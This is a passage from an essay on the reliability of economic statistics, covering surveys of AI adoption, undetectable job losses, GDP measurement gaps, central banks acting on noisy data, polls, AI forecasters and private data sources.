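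| The same survey, weighted by employment | 32% | employees, by employer | the same |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | workers | generative AI at work |
| Ramp index | 47% | Ramp's customers | a payment for an AI product that month |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54% | employees, by employer | language models |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | employees, by employer | any AI technology |

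The Real-Time Population Survey is an academic survey of individuals, modelled on the Current Population Survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are senior executives.

Different measures of AI use can give different figures for the same economy and all be correct. In a hypothetical economy of 95 firms with 5 workers each and 5 firms with 300 each, 19 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI. That is 23% of firms, but they employ 1,295 of the 1,975 workers, or 66%. If 40% of the workers at those firms use AI themselves, 26% of all workers do.

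Allen thinks differences like these are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment, which raises the rate from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the bureau's figure and the executives' 78%.

The rest of the difference must come mostly from who answers and what they are asked about. The executives' survey counted robots and autonomous vehicles as AI, but its figure for language models alone, 54%, is still well above 32%. Executives may know more about their firm's technology than whoever fills in a Census form. They may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, which Allen suggests could push their answers up. Some employees may use AI without telling their managers, and some use software without realising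 it has AI built in.

Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on how often someone must use it to be counted. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% did so every day. According to Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Gallup panel found almost 26% of workers using AI daily or several times a week in late 2025 and another 19% using it less often, so the same survey could produce a headline figure of 26% or 45%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than two thirds of whom regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

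Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit, but the businesses they cover may not be representative. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, while the Census Bureau's figure for that month was about 24%. The St. Louis Fed's data come from Ramp, whose index covers its own customers, and Goldschlag warns that such data can't give a national rate without reweighting. Payments also measure use imperfectly, since a firm can use a free chatbot or pay for a subscription that nobody opens.

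Surveys of large organisations give the highest rates of AI use. In a McKinsey survey from the spring of 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Comparing countries is also difficult. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) gives a rate of 25% for British businesses in late December 2025, when the American figure was 18%. The British question asked about current use of "some form" of AI technology, so wording may explain the gap.

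The Census Bureau's survey is still the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, because it draws its sample from a list of nearly all employers. Its answers are also consistent with one another. According to a government working paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% reported using it six months later. This shows that businesses understand the question the same way each time, though a bias in who responds would affect both figures.

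### How small a job loss the surveys could see

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses whether AI changed their total number of employees in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). Two years earlier the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. Only about 5% of businesses used AI then, so the percentages must be shares of businesses that use AI.

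The answers are reassuring, but they don't show how many jobs were affected. In a hypothetical economy with 150 million employees, 32% of them at firms that use AI, the 2.0% of those firms that cut jobs would employ about 960,000 people if they were of average size. They would cut 48,000 jobs if each cut 5% of its staff and 288,000 if each cut 30%, but the survey's answers would be the same in both cases.

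Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues mostly report no effect so far either, but they expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect a 0.5% increase. If the executives' forecast held across the US economy, about 1.1 million jobs would disappear over that period, or roughly 32,000 a month. The smallest statistically significant monthly change in the Current Population Survey's unemployment rate is 0.21 percentage points, or about 357,000 people. The employer survey is larger, but revisions to its monthly job growth can exceed 32,000. Losses at that rate would become visible over a year or two, mixed with the effects of everything else that influences hiring.

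Effects on particular groups are even harder to detect. If there were 200,000 programmers aged 22 to 25, the household survey would include about 57 of them, at about 3,500 people per respondent. A count that small has a standard error of about 13%, so the number of young programmers would have to fall by more than a third between two months a year apart before statisticians could be confident that it had fallen. Averaging over many months helps, but less than it would if the survey interviewed new people each month.

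Economists have therefore turned to private records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used files from the payroll company ADP and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Goldschlag cites this result alongside two studies that found the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, and another that found working from home predicted the fall in hiring of young people better than AI did. Large private files make it possible to detect a change in young people's employment, but they don't establish its cause.

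Occupation codes add a further delay. The current American classification dates from 2018, and statistical offices rarely revise such lists because each revision breaks the series, as the new wording broke the AI figures. New categories, such as the "prompt designers" that Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest, would help only a little, because an accountant who hands half the bookkeeping to a chatbot is still counted as an accountant. According to National Academies material on AI and the workforce, traditional measures track occupations, earnings and skills but include little about the tasks people do.

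### What GDP and price indexes leave out

GDP is the value of what a country produces, and statisticians usually add it up from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, $70 billion of it on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so GDP rises by $30 billion. The $30 billion figure is correct because other countries produced the chips and servers. A large investment boom can therefore have a modest effect on GDP, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes.

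Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the accompanying stock market boom gives about 0.6%. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

A year earlier, Furman's figures gave a very different impression. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The two are consistent because the 92% compares the growth in one kind of spending with the growth in total GDP, and doesn't allow for what would have happened without that spending. Furman said at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors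 would have grown more.

The official investment figures may also be incomplete. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimated in 2025 that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the data fully included the capital spending of five big technology companies. If this one commentator's estimate is roughly right, the omission was as large as the effect that Furman now attributes to data centres.

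Some spending is counted as an operating cost when it is really an investment. Suppose a firm pays consultants $10 million to reorganise its work around AI. If the accounts treat this as an operating cost, GDP doesn't change, because the consultants' output rises by $10 million and the firm's falls by the same amount. If they treat it as an investment, GDP is $10 million higher. Makridis and Brynjolfsson argue that most spending on building AI tools, preparing data and redesigning work is wrongly counted as an operating cost. Measured productivity would then look too low while firms are adapting and too high afterwards, when the uncounted investment pays off. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and one study found it among American manufacturers after they adopted AI.

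Free services are another gap in GDP. Someone who used to pay $300 to have a contract checked and now asks a free chatbot gets roughly the same service and keeps the $300, but the $300 of legal work drops out of GDP. If they spend the money on something else, GDP is unchanged and still excludes the free check.

Real output is hard to measure for services that improve quickly, because statisticians calculate it by dividing spending by a price index. If an AI subscription costs $20 in two consecutive years but does twice as much in the second, an index that doesn't adjust for quality shows no change in price, and so no growth in real output. An index that does adjust shows the price halving and real output doubling. If households spent $50 billion a year on such services in a $30 trillion economy, missing a doubling would understate real GDP by about 0.17%, which is small today but would grow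 with the spending.

Most AI services go to businesses, where measurement errors can make output appear to fall when it hasn't. If AI lets a lawyer draft a contract in five hours instead of ten, at $300 an hour, the client pays $1,500 instead of $3,000 for the same contract. A price index based on hourly rates shows no change, so the statistics would show the lawyer's output falling by half.

Nobody has a good way to measure the quality of an AI service. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest using benchmark scores or users' ratings. But a model that scores twice as high on a test isn't necessarily worth twice as much to its users, and a test on which every new model gets a near-perfect score can no longer measure improvement. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international guide to calculating GDP, now treats AI as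 a distinct asset, but valuing it remains difficult.

Official statistics can also overstate AI's benefits. Makridis and Brynjolfsson list costs that GDP misses, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and the loss to writers and artists whose work trained the models. When a company hires contractors to clean up after a breach, their fees even add to GDP. Most economists who write about this think that the statistics understate AI's benefits, and they are probably right about free and improving services. But that is no reason to assume that official figures will one day reveal a large hidden gain in productivity.

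Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau is more hopeful about official measures. In the slides for *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin recalls that the statistical system wasn't ready to measure the effects of computers in the 1990s, but argues that it is now better placed to measure such changes in near real time.

### What AI companies can count

Unlike surveys, AI companies' records show what people actually typed. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing the Anthropic Economic Index, based on users' conversations with Claude. It classifies conversations by the work task they resemble and by whether the person hands the task to Claude or works on it with Claude. In the first edition, software development and writing made up about half of use, and 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI has published a similar analysis of ChatGPT, and Microsoft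 one of its Copilot assistant.

Logs capture tasks within an occupation, which official statistics miss, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or a manager's knowledge. But a log covers only one company's users, so it leaves out people who use a rival's product or no AI at all. It also doesn't record what happened to the work afterwards. An index built on tasks has to infer the occupation, and a student who asks for help with a programming exercise can look much like a programmer. The 36% figure therefore describes kinds of task, not how many people in those occupations use AI.

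The companies choose what to publish, and Goldschlag points out that any private firm can decide that producing public statistics is no longer worthwhile. The companies also have a stake in what the figures show. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures, because releasing the conversations would expose the people who wrote them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, has come closest to an outside check, though on a different subject. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged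 that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host, which is a good sign. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Even if that is a sound reason, readers must trust METR's judgement on a question of great public interest while seeing little of the evidence. METR had access only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic can refuse next time.

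Businesses give statistical offices confidential records that are protected by law, and the offices publish totals using methods that others can examine. No such arrangement seems to exist yet for AI companies' usage data.

### Proposals for new statistics

Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index, for which AI companies would report how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) their models process. The companies would convert these counts to a common unit and break them down by industry and region, without identifying customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set the rules for counting. Unlike a yes-or-no question about AI use, the index would distinguish a firm that tried a chatbot once from one that depends on it.

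Tokens measure computing, not work. If a chatbot once answered a question with 2,000 tokens, and an agent now uses 200,000 to check sources and correct itself before giving the same answer, the index rises a hundredfold with no more work done. The index would also miss companies that run freely downloadable models on their own machines, and it would need every major provider to take part. It would be more useful for comparing industries at one moment than for tracking growth over several years, because the models change over time.

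Over the longer term, they would identify AI spending separately in the national accounts, ask workers which tasks they do with AI, and use time-use surveys to value what AI does in the home. The last is hard because statisticians usually value unpaid housework by the hours people put in, and Diane Coyle has pointed out that this method fails when a machine replaces those hours.

Goldschlag's proposals are cheaper because they reuse records that the government already holds. The most promising is to add occupation to the unemployment-insurance wage records. These records would cover nearly all young programmers, compared with 57 in a survey sample, with a delay of about nine months. Occupations could come from income-tax forms or from employers, who already report them in Washington state, though getting every state to do the same would be difficult. The Census Bureau could then link these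 records to its survey of businesses and compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't. This comparison wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference, because firms that take up AI differ from others in many ways.

The Commerce Department's ban on adding noise to statistics will make it harder to publish more detail. The bureau already withholds about 28% of the state-level figures from the business survey to protect respondents.

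Two bills in Congress would set up a research hub to coordinate the measurement of AI's effects on work, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also calls for. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators asked the statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result from AI. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they left unfilled. It doesn't seem to have become law.

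The main objection is that employers often can't know how many jobs they have lost to AI. Suppose a call centre loses a client, installs a chatbot and doesn't replace the ten people who leave that year. Its managers could honestly report ten jobs lost to AI, or none. Goldschlag supports asking employers such questions, but expects the answers to become less useful as AI becomes part of everything a firm does. Managers may also prefer one answer to another. A company that is shrinking because of poor sales may like to blame AI, which sounds modern, while one that fears bad publicity may report no losses. A legal duty to reply would get more firms to answer, but it would not make their answers more accurate.

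## Governing and forecasting with less reliable numbers

The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve decide on interest rates eight times a year, however reliable the latest figures are. Anyone who has to act on a noisy figure should respond to only a fraction of any change in it, and a short formula gives that fraction.

### How much of a reported change to believe

Suppose that true quarterly changes in the unemployment rate average zero and have a variance of S, and that the survey adds an unrelated random error with a variance of E. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a change or error.) A central bank that believes a share k of every reported change makes two mistakes. It ignores part of what really happened, and it treats part of the survey's error as news. Its average squared error is (1 − k)² × S + k² × E, which is smallest when

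k = S / (S + E)

If the standard deviation is 0.3 points for true changes and 0.1 for errors, k is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. The bank should then read a reported rise of 0.4 points as a rise of 0.36. If the errors are as large as the true changes, k is 0.5 and it should read the same report as a rise of 0.2.

When the rise is real, this caution causes delay. If unemployment keeps rising at the same rate, confidence grows with each report, because only the errors in the first and last figures distort the total rise. Over n quarters, the error in the average quarterly rise therefore has a variance of E/n², where E is the variance of the error in a single quarter's rise.

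| Quarters of reports | k if the error is 0.1 points | k if the error is 0.3 points | True rise so far, at 0.3 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9 points |

With the noisier survey, the bank needs three quarters to become as confident as the better survey would make it after one.

Fewer respondents have made only a small difference to how the Fed should read monthly changes in the US unemployment rate. The BLS's threshold for a significant monthly change, 0.21 points at the 90% level, implies a standard error of about 0.13. If true monthly changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, then k, the share of a reported change to treat as real, is 0.38, down from 0.46 twenty years ago. The Fed should therefore treat a reported one-month rise of 0.2 points as a rise of about 0.08, compared with 0.09 twenty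 years ago, when a single month's figure was already a weak basis for action.

The formula covers only random error. Waiting for more reports would not have corrected the 0.8-point error in Britain's employment rate in early 2024, because in each quarter people with jobs were less likely to answer.

### The Bank of England without a reliable unemployment rate

The ONS suspended its usual job figures in October 2023, while the Bank of England was considering whether to raise interest rates further. The Bank had promised to review the economy's capacity, including its supply of workers, by November. According to the MNI financial news report *BOE Labour Market Stock Take Not Ready Until Feb*, the review was late and the November meeting had to rely on the flawed survey.

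Ben Broadbent, then a deputy governor, gave the fullest account of the problem that December in *Signal versus noise* (Broadbent, 2023). He argued that losing the employment figures did little harm, because business surveys and payroll records track employment well, but that the unemployment figures were harder to replace. Unemployment had risen by just over half a percentage point in the three quarters to spring 2023 even though employment was growing, because people were coming back to look for work and not all of them found it at once. The number of benefit claimants, which ONS was using as a substitute, had not risen. People who start looking for work after studying or a long break are much less likely to claim than people who have just lost a job.

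Broadbent suspected that the claimant figures were wrong and the survey was right, partly because the survey's respondents also reported no increase in claims. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since it comes from the survey whose accuracy was in doubt.

Wages were uncertain too, although the official wage survey had kept its response rate. It showed private-sector pay, including bonuses, 7.2% higher than a year earlier, while the tax records showed 6.8%. Broadbent concluded that policy would probably react later to any shock than it would with perfect information, and that the committee would want a longer and clearer fall in wage growth before trusting it. In line with the formula, the Bank gave each figure less weight and waited for more of them.

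MNI's *Better ONS Data Suggest Easing UK Labour Market* reports that the committee's minutes that December referred to "increased uncertainties" about the data. Two months later, a researcher associated with ONS told MNI that the doubts had largely cleared up. This was too optimistic, because ONS later found a 0.8-point error in employment dating from that time.

In *Growth* (2024), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, explained that rate decisions require judging how much pressure there is on the economy's resources. By the end of that year he was calling the survey's failings a "substantial problem" (LBC, 2024). He told a House of Lords committee that it was hard to judge whether unemployment was 3.8% or 4.2%, according to a newspaper article reposted by Today in the Markets. That range is no wider than the survey's sampling error, so the true uncertainty was probably greater.

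In June 2025 the committee voted 6–3 to hold its rate at 4.25%. Deputy governor Dave Ramsden, one of the three who wanted a cut, said in *Navigating an uncertain outlook* (2025) that he had come to see the job market as clearly weakening. He said the survey's problems had led the Bank to watch a wide range of other indicators. Using more indicators helps if their errors are unrelated. In the noisier example above, averaging the survey with a second, equally noisy indicator raises k from 0.5 to 0.67.

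The minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) again cite the unemployment rate as evidence, although the figure still lacks its quality mark. Nobody seems to have shown that poor job data caused a wrong decision on interest rates. In an earlier case, initial estimates of GDP understated the boom of the late 1980s, and Broadbent thinks this error may have affected interest rates and added to the inflation that followed.

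### The Federal Reserve's two cuts in the fog

When the Fed's rate-setting committee met on 28 and 29 October 2025, the latest official unemployment rate was for August. Asked about the next meeting, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, compared the situation to driving in fog, when people slow down (MNI, *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025*, 2025).

The committee cut its rate by a quarter of a point that day, to between 3.75% and 4%. It kept the same pace with another quarter-point cut on 10 December, when the latest official unemployment figures were still for September. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025), investors had expected both cuts, and their expectations had hardly changed since the September meeting, before the shutdown.

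Members discussed the lack of data at both meetings. In October many agreed that the committee should be deliberate in its decisions, partly because it had fewer figures, while several said that other sources still gave useful signals. In December, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes, some members who wanted to hold the rate, or could have accepted doing so, said the figures due in the following weeks would help. But the main disagreement was over whether inflation or unemployment was the greater danger. At each meeting one member wanted a larger cut, while one in October and two in December wanted none.

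In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025) for December, Powell said that published job growth had averaged 40,000 a month since April. The Fed believed this was about 60,000 too high, so employment was probably falling by 20,000 a month. A central bank with a large staff of economists can make such a correction, but most employers and voters see only the published number. Powell also warned that the government shutdown might have left the next household survey figures distorted as well as volatile.

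The episode gives mild reason not to be alarmed. PBS reported before the October decision that Fed officials did not feel handicapped, and Powell expected other sources to reveal any large change in the economy, though not the details. But the job market was cooling slowly, and a missing month of data matters least when change is slow. Erica Groshen, the former head of BLS, told Fortune (2025) that central banks often act too little and too late, and that they would be even more likely to do so with less information.

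AI makes the problem harder. Some members noted in December that new technology could raise output while holding back hiring, and that this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown as it happens. The difference matters because lower interest rates can revive demand but do little for people whose work AI now does. In Broadbent's model of the economy, a central bank that is less sure about productivity should give more weight to unemployment and less to GDP growth. If AI makes productivity less predictable, the household surveys that measure unemployment become more valuable, but fewer households are answering them.

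### Budgets and benefits

A central bank can give less weight to a doubtful figure, but a benefit formula uses it without adjustment. The Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) cites ONS research showing that using supermarket till data would have lowered Britain's measured annual inflation rate by at least 0.03 percentage points between 2019 and 2025. On about £263 billion of pensions and benefits, an error of that size costs at least £78 million a year.

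The institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, counts state pensions in full. But pensions rise by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, so the inflation error doesn't affect them in a year when earnings rise fastest. Without pensions, the cost is about £38 million. Overpayments also carry forward, so if the error recurred for six years, benefits other than pensions would end up about 0.18% too high, or £230 million a year.

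When a government divides a fixed sum, an error moves money from one place to another. Suppose two cities of a million people each share £1 billion by population, and the census misses 5% of the people in one. That city gets £487 million and loses about £13 million to the other.

Subtracting one large number from another can turn a small percentage error into a large one. In late 2021 the health service knew how many people in England it had vaccinated against Covid-19, but needed the total population to work out how many remained. Its own population figures implied that about 10 million people were unvaccinated, while ONS figures implied about 5 million. The difference was less than a tenth of England's population, but it doubled the estimated number of unvaccinated people.

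Poverty figures may be the most seriously affected. Britain's come mainly from the Family Resources Survey, whose response rate has fallen from 50% to 30% since the pandemic. Its respondents also increasingly leave out benefit income, and the Resolution Foundation estimates that this omission may overstate child poverty by about 25% and pensioner poverty by about 40%. A government that raised benefits could appear to have reduced poverty by less than it had, because the survey would miss some of the extra money.

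### What wrong polls do to elections

Donors, reporters and party officials use polls to decide which candidates to take seriously, which is why Mallory McMorrow could blame Wedgewood for the collapse of her fundraising.

The effect is easiest to calculate when a rule bases a decision on poll results. To join CNN's presidential debate in June 2024, a candidate needed at least 15% in four approved national polls, among other conditions. A candidate with 14% support would reach 15% in about one in five random samples of 1,000 people, and would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching it in at least four of ten polls. Twelve false answers favoring the candidate in each poll would raise the expected share to 15% and the chance of qualifying to more than 80%. CNN's list of approved pollsters would have excluded an invented firm, but not false answers in an approved firm's panel.

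Evidence of how polls affect voters is stronger for turnout than for vote choice. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner. The political scientist Rebecca Morton and three co-authors used the change in voting day to estimate that knowing the likely winner cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were more likely to back the expected winner. An ordinary poll taken weeks before an election is far less conclusive than an exit poll, so its effect, whether or not the poll is accurate, should be much smaller. In experiments before his work on AI agents, Westwood and two colleagues also found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people surer of the outcome and less likely to vote.

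A false poll therefore probably matters most near a threshold that decides who gets money, airtime or a place on the stage.

### What forecasters need from statisticians

AI forecasters have improved quickly, which might seem to make up for worse measurement, if measurement is getting worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professionals with the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than any single program. On another test, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

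These results depend on agreed outcomes. A team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far worse than the team of the best ten, and organisers can identify the best ten only by scoring their forecasts against outcomes. For many economic questions, the outcome is an official statistic. A question about the US unemployment rate in October 2025 cannot be scored because there is no official figure, and the official figure for job growth in July 2023 has had at least five values.

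Errors in published statistics also make good forecasters hard to recognise. Suppose one forecaster typically misses the true monthly change in US unemployment by 0.05 points and another by 0.10. If the published change itself has a typical error of 0.13 points, their forecasts will miss it by about 0.14 and 0.16. The first forecaster's error is half the second's but appears only 15% smaller.

Bias is worse than random error because forecasts are scored against the published figures, so forecasters do best by reproducing the bias. A forecaster would have scored best on Britain's published employment rate for early 2024 by predicting a figure 0.8 percentage points below the true rate. An AI model trained on the published series could learn the same bias.

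A good forecast makes a noisy survey more useful. Suppose a forecaster predicts the quarterly change in unemployment with a typical error of 0.2 points, and the survey's typical error is 0.3. Combining the two gives a typical error of 0.17, compared with 0.21 from the survey alone. The formula is the same as before, except that S is now the variance of the forecast's error.

Relying on the forecast is a drawback when something unexpected happens. Suppose the forecast was for no change and the survey reports a rise of 0.9 points. The combined estimate is a rise of only 0.28, because the formula gives most of the weight to the forecast. If the survey's error were 0.1 points, the estimate would be 0.72. A better forecast helps in ordinary quarters, but only an accurate survey can reveal a sudden change quickly. If AI causes large job losses that past data give no sign of, forecasts based on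 those data would delay the response.

### Private data in place of official figures

Since at least 2018, the payroll company ADP had given the Fed free, anonymous records covering about a fifth of US private-sector workers, which Fed economists used to build a weekly measure of employment. On 28 August 2025 Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, cited the data in a speech, and ADP soon stopped providing them. Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed* reports that the reason was unclear. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an explanation in a letter that refers to reports that Powell had urgently asked the company to reverse its decision (Warren). The Fed lost one of its best substitutes for the official figures weeks before the shutdown interrupted them.

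ADP began publishing a public weekly estimate that October, which is some compensation. But the company could choose to stop, just as AI companies could stop publishing their usage figures. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) argues that private firms will always have limited data and conflicting goals, so nobody can rely on them for figures that are consistent over long periods and open to all.

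Private estimates also disagree. For September 2025, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 private-sector jobs, while Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimated a gain of 60,000, according to MNI's *US Macro Review* (2025). Such firms have data on only some employers or jobs, and they use official statistics to scale their results up to the whole country. MNI's *Fed Set To Keep Cutting Rates Despite Missing Data* points out that this lets them keep producing estimates through a short gap in official data. Over a longer gap, their estimates could drift. With about 135 million private-sector jobs, an error of 0.02% a month is 27,000 jobs, which is too small to notice in one month but adds up to more than 320,000 in a year. Private data on prices are even scarcer than private data on jobs.

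Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, acknowledged that government records differed from the labour force survey on ill health, but said that administrative data are not necessarily a panacea and that it is important to have a working survey, Personnel Today reports.

Economists have used satellite images of night-time light to estimate growth in countries where official figures are poor or dishonest. But they need reliable national accounts from elsewhere to learn how light relates to output, and satellites cannot detect whether people are looking for work.

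Private data are more useful as a source for a statistical office than as a replacement for one. The Netherlands stopped collecting prices in person in 2019, and both it and Canada now base more than 40% of their consumer price indexes on sources such as till records. In Britain the share is about 17%. A statistical office can check whom the records cover, combine data from several suppliers and publish the result free of charge. It still needs a secure supply. Britain's ONS has legal powers to request data, but in practice it mostly buys them or makes ad hoc agreements, so a supplier could stop providing them, as ADP did with the Fed. The Tony Blair Institute sensibly recommends long-term contracts, with the legal powers held in reserve.

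The other argument against alarm is that statistics have recovered before. Broadbent considers early estimates of British GDP much better now than in the 1980s. The Labour Force Survey has regained most of its sample, though Dojan reports that ONS warned the rebuilding would make the estimates less stable for a time. Both recoveries took years, and the second also took money. They are a reason to expect the figures to improve if governments pay for the work, so they are a poor argument for cutting statistical budgets.

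If private data replaced official statistics, some people would lose access to the figures. Johnson describes the rules for 36 leading American indicators, which agencies must publish on dates set in advance so that no user gets an unfair advantage. A private firm can sell its figures early to the highest bidder. Two of the private job indicators that analysts used during the shutdown had been behind a paywall until shortly before it. Investment funds and large employers could pay for them, but a small business, a trade union preparing for pay talks or a local newspaper checking a minister's claim might not be able to. People who don't use a company's services may also be missing from its data.

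The OECD already sees a less obvious form of unequal access to official statistics. The figures are free, but more people now get them through AI assistants, and the better assistants cost money. Access could then depend on a subscription even though no government decided to restrict it.
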